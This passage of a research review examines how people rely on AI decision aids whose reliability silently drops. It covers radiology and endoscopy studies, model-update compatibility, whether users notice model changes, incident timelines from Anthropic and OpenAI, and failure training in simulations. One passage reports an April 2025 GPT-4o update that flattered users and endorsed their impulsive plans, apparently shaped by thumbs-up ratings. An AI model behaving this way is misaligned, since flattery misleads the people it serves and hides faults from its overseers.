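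Someone who accepted all of the last 40 suggestions would have been right on 28 of them, or 70%. If the percentages in the table hold for those 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% overall and the very experienced ones on about 71%. So the inexperienced group followed most of the bad advice and also rejected enough good advice to do worse than the supposed AI.

The suggestions got worse during the session, from ten out of ten correct to 28 out of 40. Testing whether people adapted requires comparing their early decisions with their late ones, but the accuracy figures compare mammograms that had correct suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones. Suppose a group was right on 25% of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions. It might have been right on about 25% throughout, or on 10% of the first three, 20% of the next three, 30% of the next three and 40%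 of the last three. Both patterns average 25%, but the group learned to be careful only in the second.

The radiologists also had little experience to unlearn after only ten cases. An aid that is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of making ten correct suggestions in a row, so a sensible radiologist would not yet have treated this one as infallible. Sánchez would expect far fewer than 12 errors in 40 cases from a system in clinical use, so a hospital can't use the results to estimate how much accuracy its own radiologists would lose.

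To measure the harm exactly, researchers also need to know how well the readers do alone on the same scans. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the National Health Service interpreted 60 breast examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This study also shows the effect of isolated errors rather than a lasting drop, and the researchers deliberately included more errors than usual.

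Professionals may also have less skill to fall back on after a long period with a good aid. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres began using AI detection routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because differences between the patients or the seasons could also explain it. If AI use did cause the drop, an endoscopist who ignores a failing aid will do worse than they did before they had it.

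### Rejecting bad advice without losing the good

A user can protect themselves from a worse aid by ignoring all its recommendations. This is close to the best response in theory for the radiologist whose aid falls to 60%, but a poor one if the aid has got worse only for some cases. Suppose half of her scans now come from a new scanner. Her aid is still right on 90% of the old scanner's images but only 50% of the new one's, so its overall reliability is 70%. If she ignores it entirely, she is right on 80% of scans. If she keeps using it well on the old scanner's images and ignores it on the new one's, she is right on about 86%.

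To detect this selective adaptation, researchers need to look at what people do with good advice as well as bad. Liu does this with a second measure, for experiments in which an aid makes occasional errors and people answer both before and after its advice. When the advice is wrong, he compares the share of first answers that are correct with the share of final answers that are. When it is right, he looks at how often people correct mistakes in their first answers.

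He applied the measure to two studies by Küper, Krämer and colleagues. In one, 244 people made judgements about art. In the other, 223 dermatology professionals, with an average of about 15 years' experience, judged skin conditions. In both, participants made 24 judgements, and the AI gave wrong advice on five.

| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before wrong advice | 51% | 51% |
| Correct after wrong advice | 34% | 44% |
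| Correct answers abandoned after wrong advice | 33% | 15% |
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 31% | 10% |

Wrong advice hurt the dermatologists less, but they were also much less likely to benefit from right advice. On average, people in both studies followed right advice no more readily than wrong advice. Participants in the art study changed about a third of their answers whether the advice was right or wrong. The wrong advice may have come on more confusing cases, so the two rows are not perfectly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that people could tell which advice to trust.

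Differences between participants in the art study suggest the same thing. Those who did better on the five cases with wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 with right advice (a correlation of −0.42). The correlation was stronger (−0.61) when the measure was how well people kept their own first answers against wrong advice. It was weaker among the dermatologists. To a considerable extent, the people who seemed good at resisting errors were people who seldom changed their minds. Because far more of the advice was right than wrong, this reluctance could lower their scores more than it could raise them.

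These correlations come from an AI whose quality did not change, so they can't show that people become indiscriminate after a drop. But they help explain why a rise in rejected advice is ambiguous. If a hospital's aid gets worse and its doctors overrule it more often, some may have learned where it now fails, while others may just ignore its advice. The two groups may look equally good on the cases the aid gets wrong.

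People can also score low after wrong advice for reasons unrelated to the advice. Liu reanalysed a trip-planning experiment in which 258 people worked on tasks of varying complexity. Their final accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across the conditions, but the accuracy of their first answers had varied in almost the same way. The range therefore doesn't by itself show that complex tasks make people more vulnerable to bad advice. On average, accuracy was 47.3% before the wrong advice and 45.7% after it. Most of the people who were wrong at the end had been wrong before they received any advice.

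## What happens when an AI model is updated

An update can make an aid more accurate on average and still harm the people who know it best. They have learned which cases the old model gets wrong and accept its advice on the rest, but the new model may fail on cases where they learned to trust the old one.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The new model makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but the doctor is likely to accept them because she still trusts the AI on those patients.

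### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score. Of the cases the old model got right, it is the share that the new model also gets right:

C = cases both models get right / cases the old model got right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned which 80. She accepts its advice on those and decides the other 20 correctly herself, so all 100 decisions are right. The new model is right on 85 cases but wrong on 10 of the original 80, so compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. If she keeps accepting advice on the same 80 cases, she accepts 10 wrong answers and her accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. She gains nothing from the 15 cases that only the new model gets right, because she was already deciding them correctly herself.

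A colleague who accepts all of the model's answers goes from 80% to 85% correct, so the update helps this less careful user even though it hurts the more careful one. If the careful user learns where the new model fails, she can get back to 100% and will have only 15 cases to handle alone.

This update raised the aid's overall reliability, so it isn't strictly silent degradation. But in the cases where she accepts its advice, its reliability has fallen from 100% to 87.5%.

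Her accuracy falls by the old model's accuracy multiplied by 1 − C, which here is 0.8 × 0.125, or 10 percentage points. The drop is the same however well she handles the remaining cases. If she were right on only 15 of those 20, her accuracy would fall from 95% to 85%.

A score of 87.5% is not especially high for a new model that is right on 85 of 100 cases. The lowest such a model could score is about 81%, if all 15 of its errors were on cases the old model got right. It would score about 85% if its errors were unrelated to the old model's.

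### An aid updated in the middle of a task

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates on workers from the online marketplace MTurk. Each worker inspected 150 box-like objects with the help of an AI called Marvin, which labelled each one "defective" or "not defective" and was right 80% of the time. The true labels were random, so workers could not get better at the task itself and could only learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

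A worker who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Pressing "compute" instead always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting all of Marvin's answers also earned nothing on average, because 80 gains of 4 cents cancel out 20 losses of 16 cents.

After 75 objects, the researchers updated Marvin to a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, Marvin still failed on the same kinds of object, but less often. A second group received a compatible update, which removed some errors and added none. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. A third group received an incompatible update, so Marvin also failed on objects it used to get right.

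Workers' scores rose as they learned where Marvin, the AI, failed, and then levelled off. The compatible update raised scores, but the incompatible one lowered them below the level workers reached with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. After that drop, scores levelled off again. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, says that scores eventually returned to their earlier level, but warns that the period of relearning could be dangerous in a hospital.

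In the 100-case example, the model update reduces the earnings from the user's old rule from $3.20 to $1.20, only 20 cents more than the user would earn by accepting everything.

The incompatible update also made Marvin's failures harder to describe, since they now depended on three features of an object instead of two. Workers might have recovered faster if the new pattern had been as simple as the old one. The paper doesn't report whether anyone told them about the update, so the experiment shows how much relearning hurts performance, but not how long people take to realise they need to relearn.

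### Training a model to avoid new errors

Ordinary retraining does little to protect what users have learned about when to trust a model. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, using data on reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The second model was always better at telling the two outcomes apart, but it was right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the first had got right, a measure called compatibility. A model trained on 200 examples is a weak starting point, so updates to a mature product may be more compatible.

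Developers train a model by minimising its loss, a number that is larger when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The standard loss for one case is −ln(p), where p is that probability. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for cases that the old model got right:

new loss = loss + λ × (loss if the old model was right, otherwise 0)

If the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, its loss is 0.51. With λ set to 1, the loss doubles to 1.02 if the old model got that case right. With λ set to 4, a case the old model got right counts five times as much as one it got wrong. Raising λ therefore increases the training penalty for new errors relative to errors the old model also made.

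Developers could make the new model somewhat more compatible with the old one without losing much accuracy, but pushing compatibility further made the new model noticeably less accurate. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because it copied the judgements of a less accurate model.

Whether it is worth giving up some overall accuracy to avoid new errors depends on the users. Suppose the developer in the 100-case example could release a model that is right on only 83 cases but wrong on just 2 of the 80 that the old model got right. The user who keeps her old rule would be right on 98% of cases instead of 90%, while her colleague who accepts everything would be right on 83% instead of 85%.

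The developer could instead teach users where the new model fails. Bansal and colleagues doubt this is always practical, because updates may be frequent and there is often no way to summarise the changes in terms people understand. Hatherley calls this second difficulty "update opacity". In one of his examples, a doctor enters the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and she can't see why it changed. She could face the same problem without an update if she worked at two hospitals that had each retrained the system on their own patients.

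### Whether people can tell that the model has changed

Users have little reason to relearn an aid if they don't know it has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people online to identify faces in portraits from the American Civil War. In each of eight trials, a facial recognition model listed possible matches for a portrait, and participants looked through them for the same person. The website randomly chose either a model that Microsoft released in 2017 or its more accurate successor from 2021. After each trial except the first, participants said whether they thought the model was the same as in the previous trial.

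Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of comparisons where the model had changed and in 62% where it had not, so these figures are no evidence that they could tell the difference. Mohanty and colleagues describe participants as better at identifying changes than at noticing that the model had stayed the same, but anyone who usually answers "different" will produce that pattern.

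The screen gave participants a strong clue by showing how many results the model returned in each trial. The old model returned 378 on average, and the new one returned 20. The screen also showed how long each search took, which the researchers varied with artificial delays. Neither figure predicted participants' answers. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that people relied on how accurate each model had seemed, although one passage of the paper gives this effect in the opposite direction. Apparent accuracy was a poor guide because the portrait usually changed between trials too, and some portraits were harder to match than others.

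Participants still rated the new model higher, at 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, versus 18 for the old one. Like Ben, the pharmacist in the earlier example, they revised their opinion of the aid without noticing that it had changed. With the new model, they also spent about 17 seconds less on each search, scrolled through about 12 fewer results and were more likely to declare a match. Believing that the model had changed made almost no difference to what they did, so they seem to have been responding to the results on the screen.

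The new model also helped participants a little. Of the true matches that appeared in the results, they found 56% with the old model and 63% with the new one. With either model, about one in five of the matches they declared was wrong. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but they didn't count true matches that the model failed to list. In a separate test, the old model found 54% of true matches and the new one 76%. Multiplying these rates suggests that participants would find about 30% of all true matches with the old model and 48% with the new one. They may therefore have benefited substantially from an update they couldn't detect.

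Because the website chose models at random, many of the changes were downgrades, and participants generally did not detect changes. But a downgrade could be reversed in the next trial, and participants knew to look for changes. The experiment therefore can't show how long people would take to notice a lasting decline during ordinary work.

In a second study, ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in Civil War portraits, could use a button to switch between the "old" and "new" models for two weeks. They chose the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both for 19. They knew that one model was newer but had to guess what it did better, and their theories conflicted. One thought the new model could read words written on the photos, and others thought the old one was slower, although both took the same time.

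An update notice may be useful even without details. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update made it worse, and other research in which simply telling people about an update helped repair trust after failures.

### When AI services got worse

A service can get worse when its provider changes the model or the software around it. The dates below come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by a user named Fitch.

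| Change | Began | Fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude: likeliest next word sometimes dropped | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 9–18 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
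| Claude Code: instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |
| ChatGPT: excessive agreement with users | 24–25 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| Codex: fault in how it ran other programs | 1 October 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 100 |

In the first incident, users of Anthropic's AI model Claude began complaining in early August 2025. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August. At the start, the routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. If one in ten normal answers is poor and every misrouted request gets a poor answer, the share of poor answers rises from 10% to 10.7%. An ideal observer would need to see about 16,000 answers to reach 100 to 1 odds that the share had risen.

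Once the wrong kind of server had answered a user, it was likely to answer that user's follow-up questions too, so a few people had a much worse experience than the average suggests. A change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic then made the fault worse, and at its peak on 31 August it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Some users now saw serious problems while others saw none, so their reports seemed contradictory.

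Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the faults. The tests were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its final answers could still pass. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

In 2026, users were the first to notice when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, seemed to become less intelligent and more forgetful. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems. A fault was deleting the model's reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change hid the fault in most of the sessions where engineers might have seen it. The code had passed human and automated reviews, and finding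 the cause took over a week.

Anthropic itself found the harm from the third change, an instruction to keep answers short, while investigating the complaints. It had added the instruction after several weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. When engineers removed instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic had explained the cut in reasoning in a message inside the product. When users complained, the company added more notices and made the setting easier to change. Even so, most people kept the lower setting. Some may have preferred the faster answers, and others may never have read the messages.

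In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Within two days of the full release, user feedback and internal checks had convinced the company that something was wrong.

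Unlike a simple increase in errors, the fault in this case, flattery, pleased people. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. A provider that relies on user complaints may therefore take longer to learn of a problem when the worse answers are also more flattering.

The longest delay in the table involved Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. After users reported that it had got worse, the company investigated. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found smaller issues and shifts in behaviour but no single large cause. According to Fitch, one fault remained after that investigation. A security measure changed the settings that Codex passed to other programs, which then fell back on alternatives without an obvious error message. The fault appeared only in released versions and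 on computers set up in certain ways. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026 and dates the fix to the next day. This is his own account, and it doesn't show how much of the wider dissatisfaction the fault caused.

A provider's tests can also detect a decline that users may not notice. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures in a safety document OpenAI published the same day. It still made fewer errors than the August model. The document gave the factual error rates only in a chart. The new version's score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a harder set from 27.2 to 22.8.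 Someone who asks ChatGPT an occasional health question would be unlikely to notice a difference of this size, but would easily see that the answers had become shorter.

### What complaints can and can't show

Complaints helped uncover most of these faults, but they don't show how many people noticed them. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of people who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. It does not say how many noticed worse answers. Those who didn't complain may have overlooked the problem, blamed their own instructions or not bothered to report it.

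People also complain more over time about models that have not changed. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study by Chen, Zhu and Zheng of more than 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. Returning users became harsher, and new users were harsher from their first vote than new users a year earlier.

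The researchers conclude that people's standards rose as they got used to better models. They found the same trend across languages and difficulty levels, so a change in the questions is a less likely explanation. But an unchanged model can become less useful as its knowledge goes out of date, so some of the extra dissatisfaction may have been justified.

A provider could estimate how much dissatisfaction comes from a real fault, rather than from rising standards, by surveying random samples of affected and unaffected users. Suppose 20% of affected users and 15% of unaffected users say that answers have got worse recently. The fault would then account for only about a quarter of the affected users' reports (5 of the 20 percentage points), and 80% of affected users would not report a decline even when asked.

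## Whether training with rare failures helps

People who have only seen an aid work well may not recognise its failures. An instructor can include some failures in training so that the first one at work doesn't surprise them. Whether this prepares people for an unannounced drop in reliability depends on what they learn from those failures.

### What training can teach

Training can teach people that an aid sometimes fails, how and where it fails, and that its failure rate can change. A radiologist might learn that her aid misses some tumours, that most of the tumours it misses are in dense tissue, and that a software update could make the aid miss more.

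Knowing that an aid can fail doesn't prepare a trainee for a change in how often it fails. Suppose her instructor says that the aid is wrong on 10% of scans. If its error rate later rises to 20%, no single error surprises her, because she expects some. If she has never considered that the rate could change, then, like the Bayesian learner in the ship experiments, she won't conclude that the aid has changed, however many errors she sees.

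People who know that an aid's accuracy can change can weigh that possibility against the evidence. An ideal observer who starts with even odds needs about 104 cases to reach odds of 100 to 1 that accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%. One who starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a fall needs log evidence of ln(100 × 1,000), or about 11.5, instead of 4.6. That takes about 259 cases, or nearly eight more working days at 20 scans a day. Starting with such long odds is reasonable if drops are that rare, so training should give people realistic odds rather than teach them to suspect every aid.

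Knowing where the aid fails can speed up detection. Suppose a quarter of the radiologist's scans show dense tissue, and the aid is wrong on 20% of those. After an update it is wrong on 60% of them, and nothing else changes, so its overall error rate rises from 10% to 20%. An ideal observer who watches only the dense scans needs about 12 of them, or about 48 scans in total, to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of a change. Someone who counts errors on all scans alike needs 104. But if the extra errors fall on the other scans, an observer who watches only dense tissue will see no change.

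### Why rare failures teach little by themselves

If an aid is wrong in 5% of cases, about 36% of trainees who practise on 20 cases will see no errors, and another 38% will see only one. An instructor who wants 95% of trainees to see at least one error needs to show each of them 59 cases. If half of the errors are misses and half are false alarms, only about 15% of trainees will see both kinds within 20 cases.

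People who learn about a rare event from experience also tend to act as if it were rarer than it is. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between two options with different payoffs. Half the students read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half clicked two buttons to sample outcomes as often as they liked, then chose one button for a real payoff.

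One of the problems resembles the decision to check an aid's advice, which takes a little effort every time but can avoid an occasional large loss. Students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better, since the gamble lost 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned about the options by drawing from them. All 12 students who had drawn the large loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, but only six of the other 13 did.

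Hertwig and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, students drew few samples, with a median of 15 for both buttons together, and a small sample is more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. Similarly, if 1,000 trainees each see 20 cases from a 90% reliable aid, about 392 will see fewer than the expected two errors and 323 will see more. Second, students gave more weight to recent draws, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The second half of their draws predicted 75% of their final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

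Researchers disagree about how much of the underweighting of rare events is psychological. According to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), Fox and Hadar suggest that small samples account for it, meaning that people correctly weigh what they saw but happened to see too little. Barron and Ursino argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error.

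The competing explanations call for different training. If small samples are the only problem, an instructor can solve it by adding enough failures to the training. If people also give less weight to what they saw a while ago, the effect of those failures will fade as good cases accumulate, and trainees will need to see new failures from time to time.

### Training with a diagnostic aid that fails

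The students who drew samples were not told the odds, whereas trainees usually practise with an aid and are also told that it can fail. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether such a warning is enough. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that controlled oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it.

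Participants could check a diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs to see their readings for ten seconds each. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared, so checking took time away from other work.

Bahner, Hueper and Manzey (2008) included wrong diagnoses in the training of some of their participants. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. In the test, five of all 24 participants (21%) followed a wrong diagnosis. That is too few to show whether the training reduced this error, since even a four-to-one split between two equal groups could easily be chance. In an earlier paper, the same researchers found that encountering wrong diagnoses did not make people look for faults more often when the aid gave no alert.

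Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested the opposite failure. They warned all their participants, engineering students, that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid overlooked two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter went through the results with them to make sure they knew about the misses. For the other half, the aid was right on all ten.

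The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled 11 correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. The researchers counted a fault as undetected if the student had not reported it before the system reached an extremely critical state.

| | Warning only | Warning and two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
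| Did not detect the first fault that the aid overlooked | 80% | 18% |
| Did not detect the second | 22% | 18% |

These percentages come from only about ten students per group, but the difference at the first miss is too large to be due to chance. The warning alone did little to help students who then saw the aid get everything right.

By the second miss the difference had almost disappeared, apparently because the students in the warning-only group had learned from the first. They learned about as much from one failure in the test as other students had from two in training. If an aid gets worse and stays worse, users will soon see it fail anyway, so this training mainly protects them from the first failure. That may be enough to justify the training when a single error can kill someone. The training also matters more where errors stay hidden. In the simulation an overlooked fault soon became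 obvious, but a radiologist may not hear about an overlooked tumour for months, if at all.

### Protection against one kind of failure

Students who had met misses in training handled the wrong diagnosis at the end no better than the other group. In both groups, students checked on average about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. Overall, 74% of students followed the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who caught the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis.

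Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge each of an aid's functions separately, and that training should therefore include failures of every function. They consider it desirable that people can make these separate judgments, because an aid that misses some faults may still diagnose the ones it detects well.

A later experiment with a similar simulation found the same gap. Forty-five people each trained for three and a half hours with an aid that always worked, one that missed faults, or one that misdiagnosed them. A week later, they all faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with misses were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than misses did. The groups started the test with different levels of trust, but those differences disappeared during it.

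Training with misses might even make an aid's diagnoses seem more credible. A trainee who sees an aid overlook two faults and diagnose the other eight correctly could conclude that it is right whenever it raises an alarm. That conclusion is sensible until the aid starts to fail in a new way, as it may after an update.

### Whether the protection lasts

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, examined what happens when an aid works well for a while after a failure. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students in four equal groups trained with an aid that was always right. They were told that it was very reliable but not perfect.

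In the main session, the aid gave two of the four groups a wrong diagnosis straight away. A wrong repair left the warning light red, so students who followed the wrong advice could see that it had not worked. The aid then gave five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
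|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

In total, nine of the 44 students without an earlier failure followed the wrong advice, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced one. The difference is statistically significant, and Manzey and colleagues treat it as evidence that experiencing a failure protects people. But it comes almost entirely from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses in between. Among those who had seen 20, the number who followed the wrong advice differed by one between the two groups.

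The protection may therefore have faded, as it would if people discount older events. But the numbers are too small to be sure, and the researchers found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses.

The checking data suggest that the effect lasted. In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, students who had experienced an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. This gap did not narrow over two hours. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students kept checking even after they had started to trust the aid again, which is what an instructor would want.

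Two hours is still short compared with the months someone might use a real aid. The early failure also came at the start of the main session rather than in training, so the experiment can't show whether the failure's effect would last overnight or through a week's holiday.

Another experiment changed an aid's reliability between training and testing. Forty people practised for three hours on a process control simulation with a system that was 100% or 50% reliable. They then worked for two and a half hours with one that was 100% or 60% reliable. Throughout, they could choose among six levels of automation, but most of them rarely switched. The system's reliability in training made little difference to their performance or to how well they monitored the system. Its current reliability mattered more. People performed worse and had less confidence in themselves when it was low, and they monitored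 the system less carefully when it was high.

People who had only known a perfect system coped with a 60% reliable one about as well as people who had trained with a poor one. The researchers take this as a sign that people can adapt when reliability changes between sessions. The result is less encouraging for failure training, because three hours with a system that failed half the time had little lasting effect. However, averages over a whole session could hide a short-lived benefit. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the groups differed greatly at the first miss and hardly at all at the second, so combining the two would have made the training look much less effective.

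### Checking without taking anything in

Training can make people open more readings without making them think about what the readings mean. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid, which diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Eighteen students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

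Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the contradiction.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the final wrong diagnosis and asked students what they had seen. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis. Five of them had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five couldn't report them correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it was actually much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway.

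Instructors who count how often trainees check can therefore overestimate what the trainees have learned. They could instead ask trainees to say what each reading indicates before accepting a diagnosis.

Findings like these may help explain why *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey wrote with Parasuraman, is more pessimistic. It concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's advice instead of examining a case oneself. The experiments with planted failures are compatible with that conclusion, since training can make an error less common without eliminating it.

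### When training makes people too suspicious

A memorable failure can also lead people to reject an aid that is still good. The students in the second experiment lost a good deal of trust after one wrong diagnosis, even though they knew beforehand that the aid was imperfect. *Leaving money on the table* found that people tend to give good aids too little weight. Failure training could make this worse.

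Training with planted failures also misrepresents how often the aid fails. When an aid misses two of ten faults in training, trainees may conclude that it fails 20% of the time. If the real rate is 5%, they will give its advice too little weight.

The contingent cutoff model gives a rough idea of how such training could affect accuracy. The radiologist from the earlier examples is right on 80% of scans alone. With an aid that is 95% reliable and the best cutoffs for it, she is right on about 95.5%. If training has led her to use the cutoffs suited to an 80% aid, she is right on about 93.0%. But if the aid then falls to 60% and she doesn't adjust, she is right on 77.4% of scans with those cutoffs, compared with 67.0% with the cutoffs for a 95% aid.

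The exaggerated failure rate can lead her to under-use a good aid. As with other under-use, this makes her more accurate in the long run only if the aid is degraded for more than about 19% of her scans. An instructor can try to prevent it by telling trainees that the failures are planted and giving them the real rate, though Hertwig and colleagues' results suggest that people may give more weight to what they saw than to what they were told.

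Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Manzey and colleagues compare how often their groups rejected correct diagnoses, so their experiments can't show whether training with failures made students reject more of them. Students who had met an early failure did not take significantly longer over each diagnosis, so the additional checking seems to have taken little time.

### Training people in good habits

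Newer work has tried to teach good habits directly. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), participants used a machine-learning aid to help them gather evidence about how ships were moving. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes earlier work of this kind, in which people had to pick out a ship that was either shadowing theirs by moving parallel to it or hunting it by gradually coming closer.

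People in such tasks often stop gathering evidence too soon and seldom use an aid appropriately. Patton and colleagues therefore first made participants collect a lot of evidence and use the aid, then let them decide for themselves. Participants then collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required, but still performed better than they had on trials without the aid.

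That comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed, because an aid and practice can each improve decisions without any special training. Adding a group that used the same aid without the required first phase would make the training's effect clearer.

The habits taught in this training could also have opposite effects if the aid gets worse without warning. Gathering more evidence makes people more likely to notice that the aid is wrong, but using the aid more often exposes them to more of its errors. The study did not test either effect because it was designed to help people benefit from a useful aid.

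Other training aims to help people judge their own performance more accurately. In a 2023 experiment by He and colleagues, 249 people solved two batches of logical reasoning problems with advice from an AI, and some of them took a tutorial. Among those who had misjudged their performance on the first batch, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14 after the tutorial. Some of this improvement would probably have happened without the tutorial, because people whose first estimate is far off tend to come closer the next time.

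Liu reanalysed these data in his study of how performance holds up under bad advice. He estimated that the tutorial changed people's accuracy by −1.4 percentage points on problems where the AI was wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +6. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible.

Someone who learns that they solve 60% of problems instead of 80% still doesn't know which advice is wrong. A lower opinion of their own ability may even make them more willing to accept bad advice, as seems to have happened with the chess players who blamed themselves for their assistant's mistakes.

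### Training for a change in the failure rate

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained people on an aid whose failure rate changes and then tested them on a silent drop. The closest data come from experiments on whether people detect drops. In Tan, Xu and Ma's experiment, participants inspected smartphone screens, and each went through eight real drops and four scenarios without one. If the order of the scenarios varied between participants, comparing early and late ones could show whether people get better at noticing drops with practice.

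A direct test would need at least two groups who see the same number of failures in training. One group would see failures at a steady rate, and the other would see them become more common partway through some sessions. Both groups would then use an aid that works well for a long time before it gets worse. If the second group noticed the drop sooner without making more false reports, the benefit would have to come from learning that the failure rate can change, since both groups would know equally well that the aid can fail.

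Some training sessions would need to have no drop in the aid's performance. If every session had one, trainees could do well by always reporting a change, and they would take that habit back to work.

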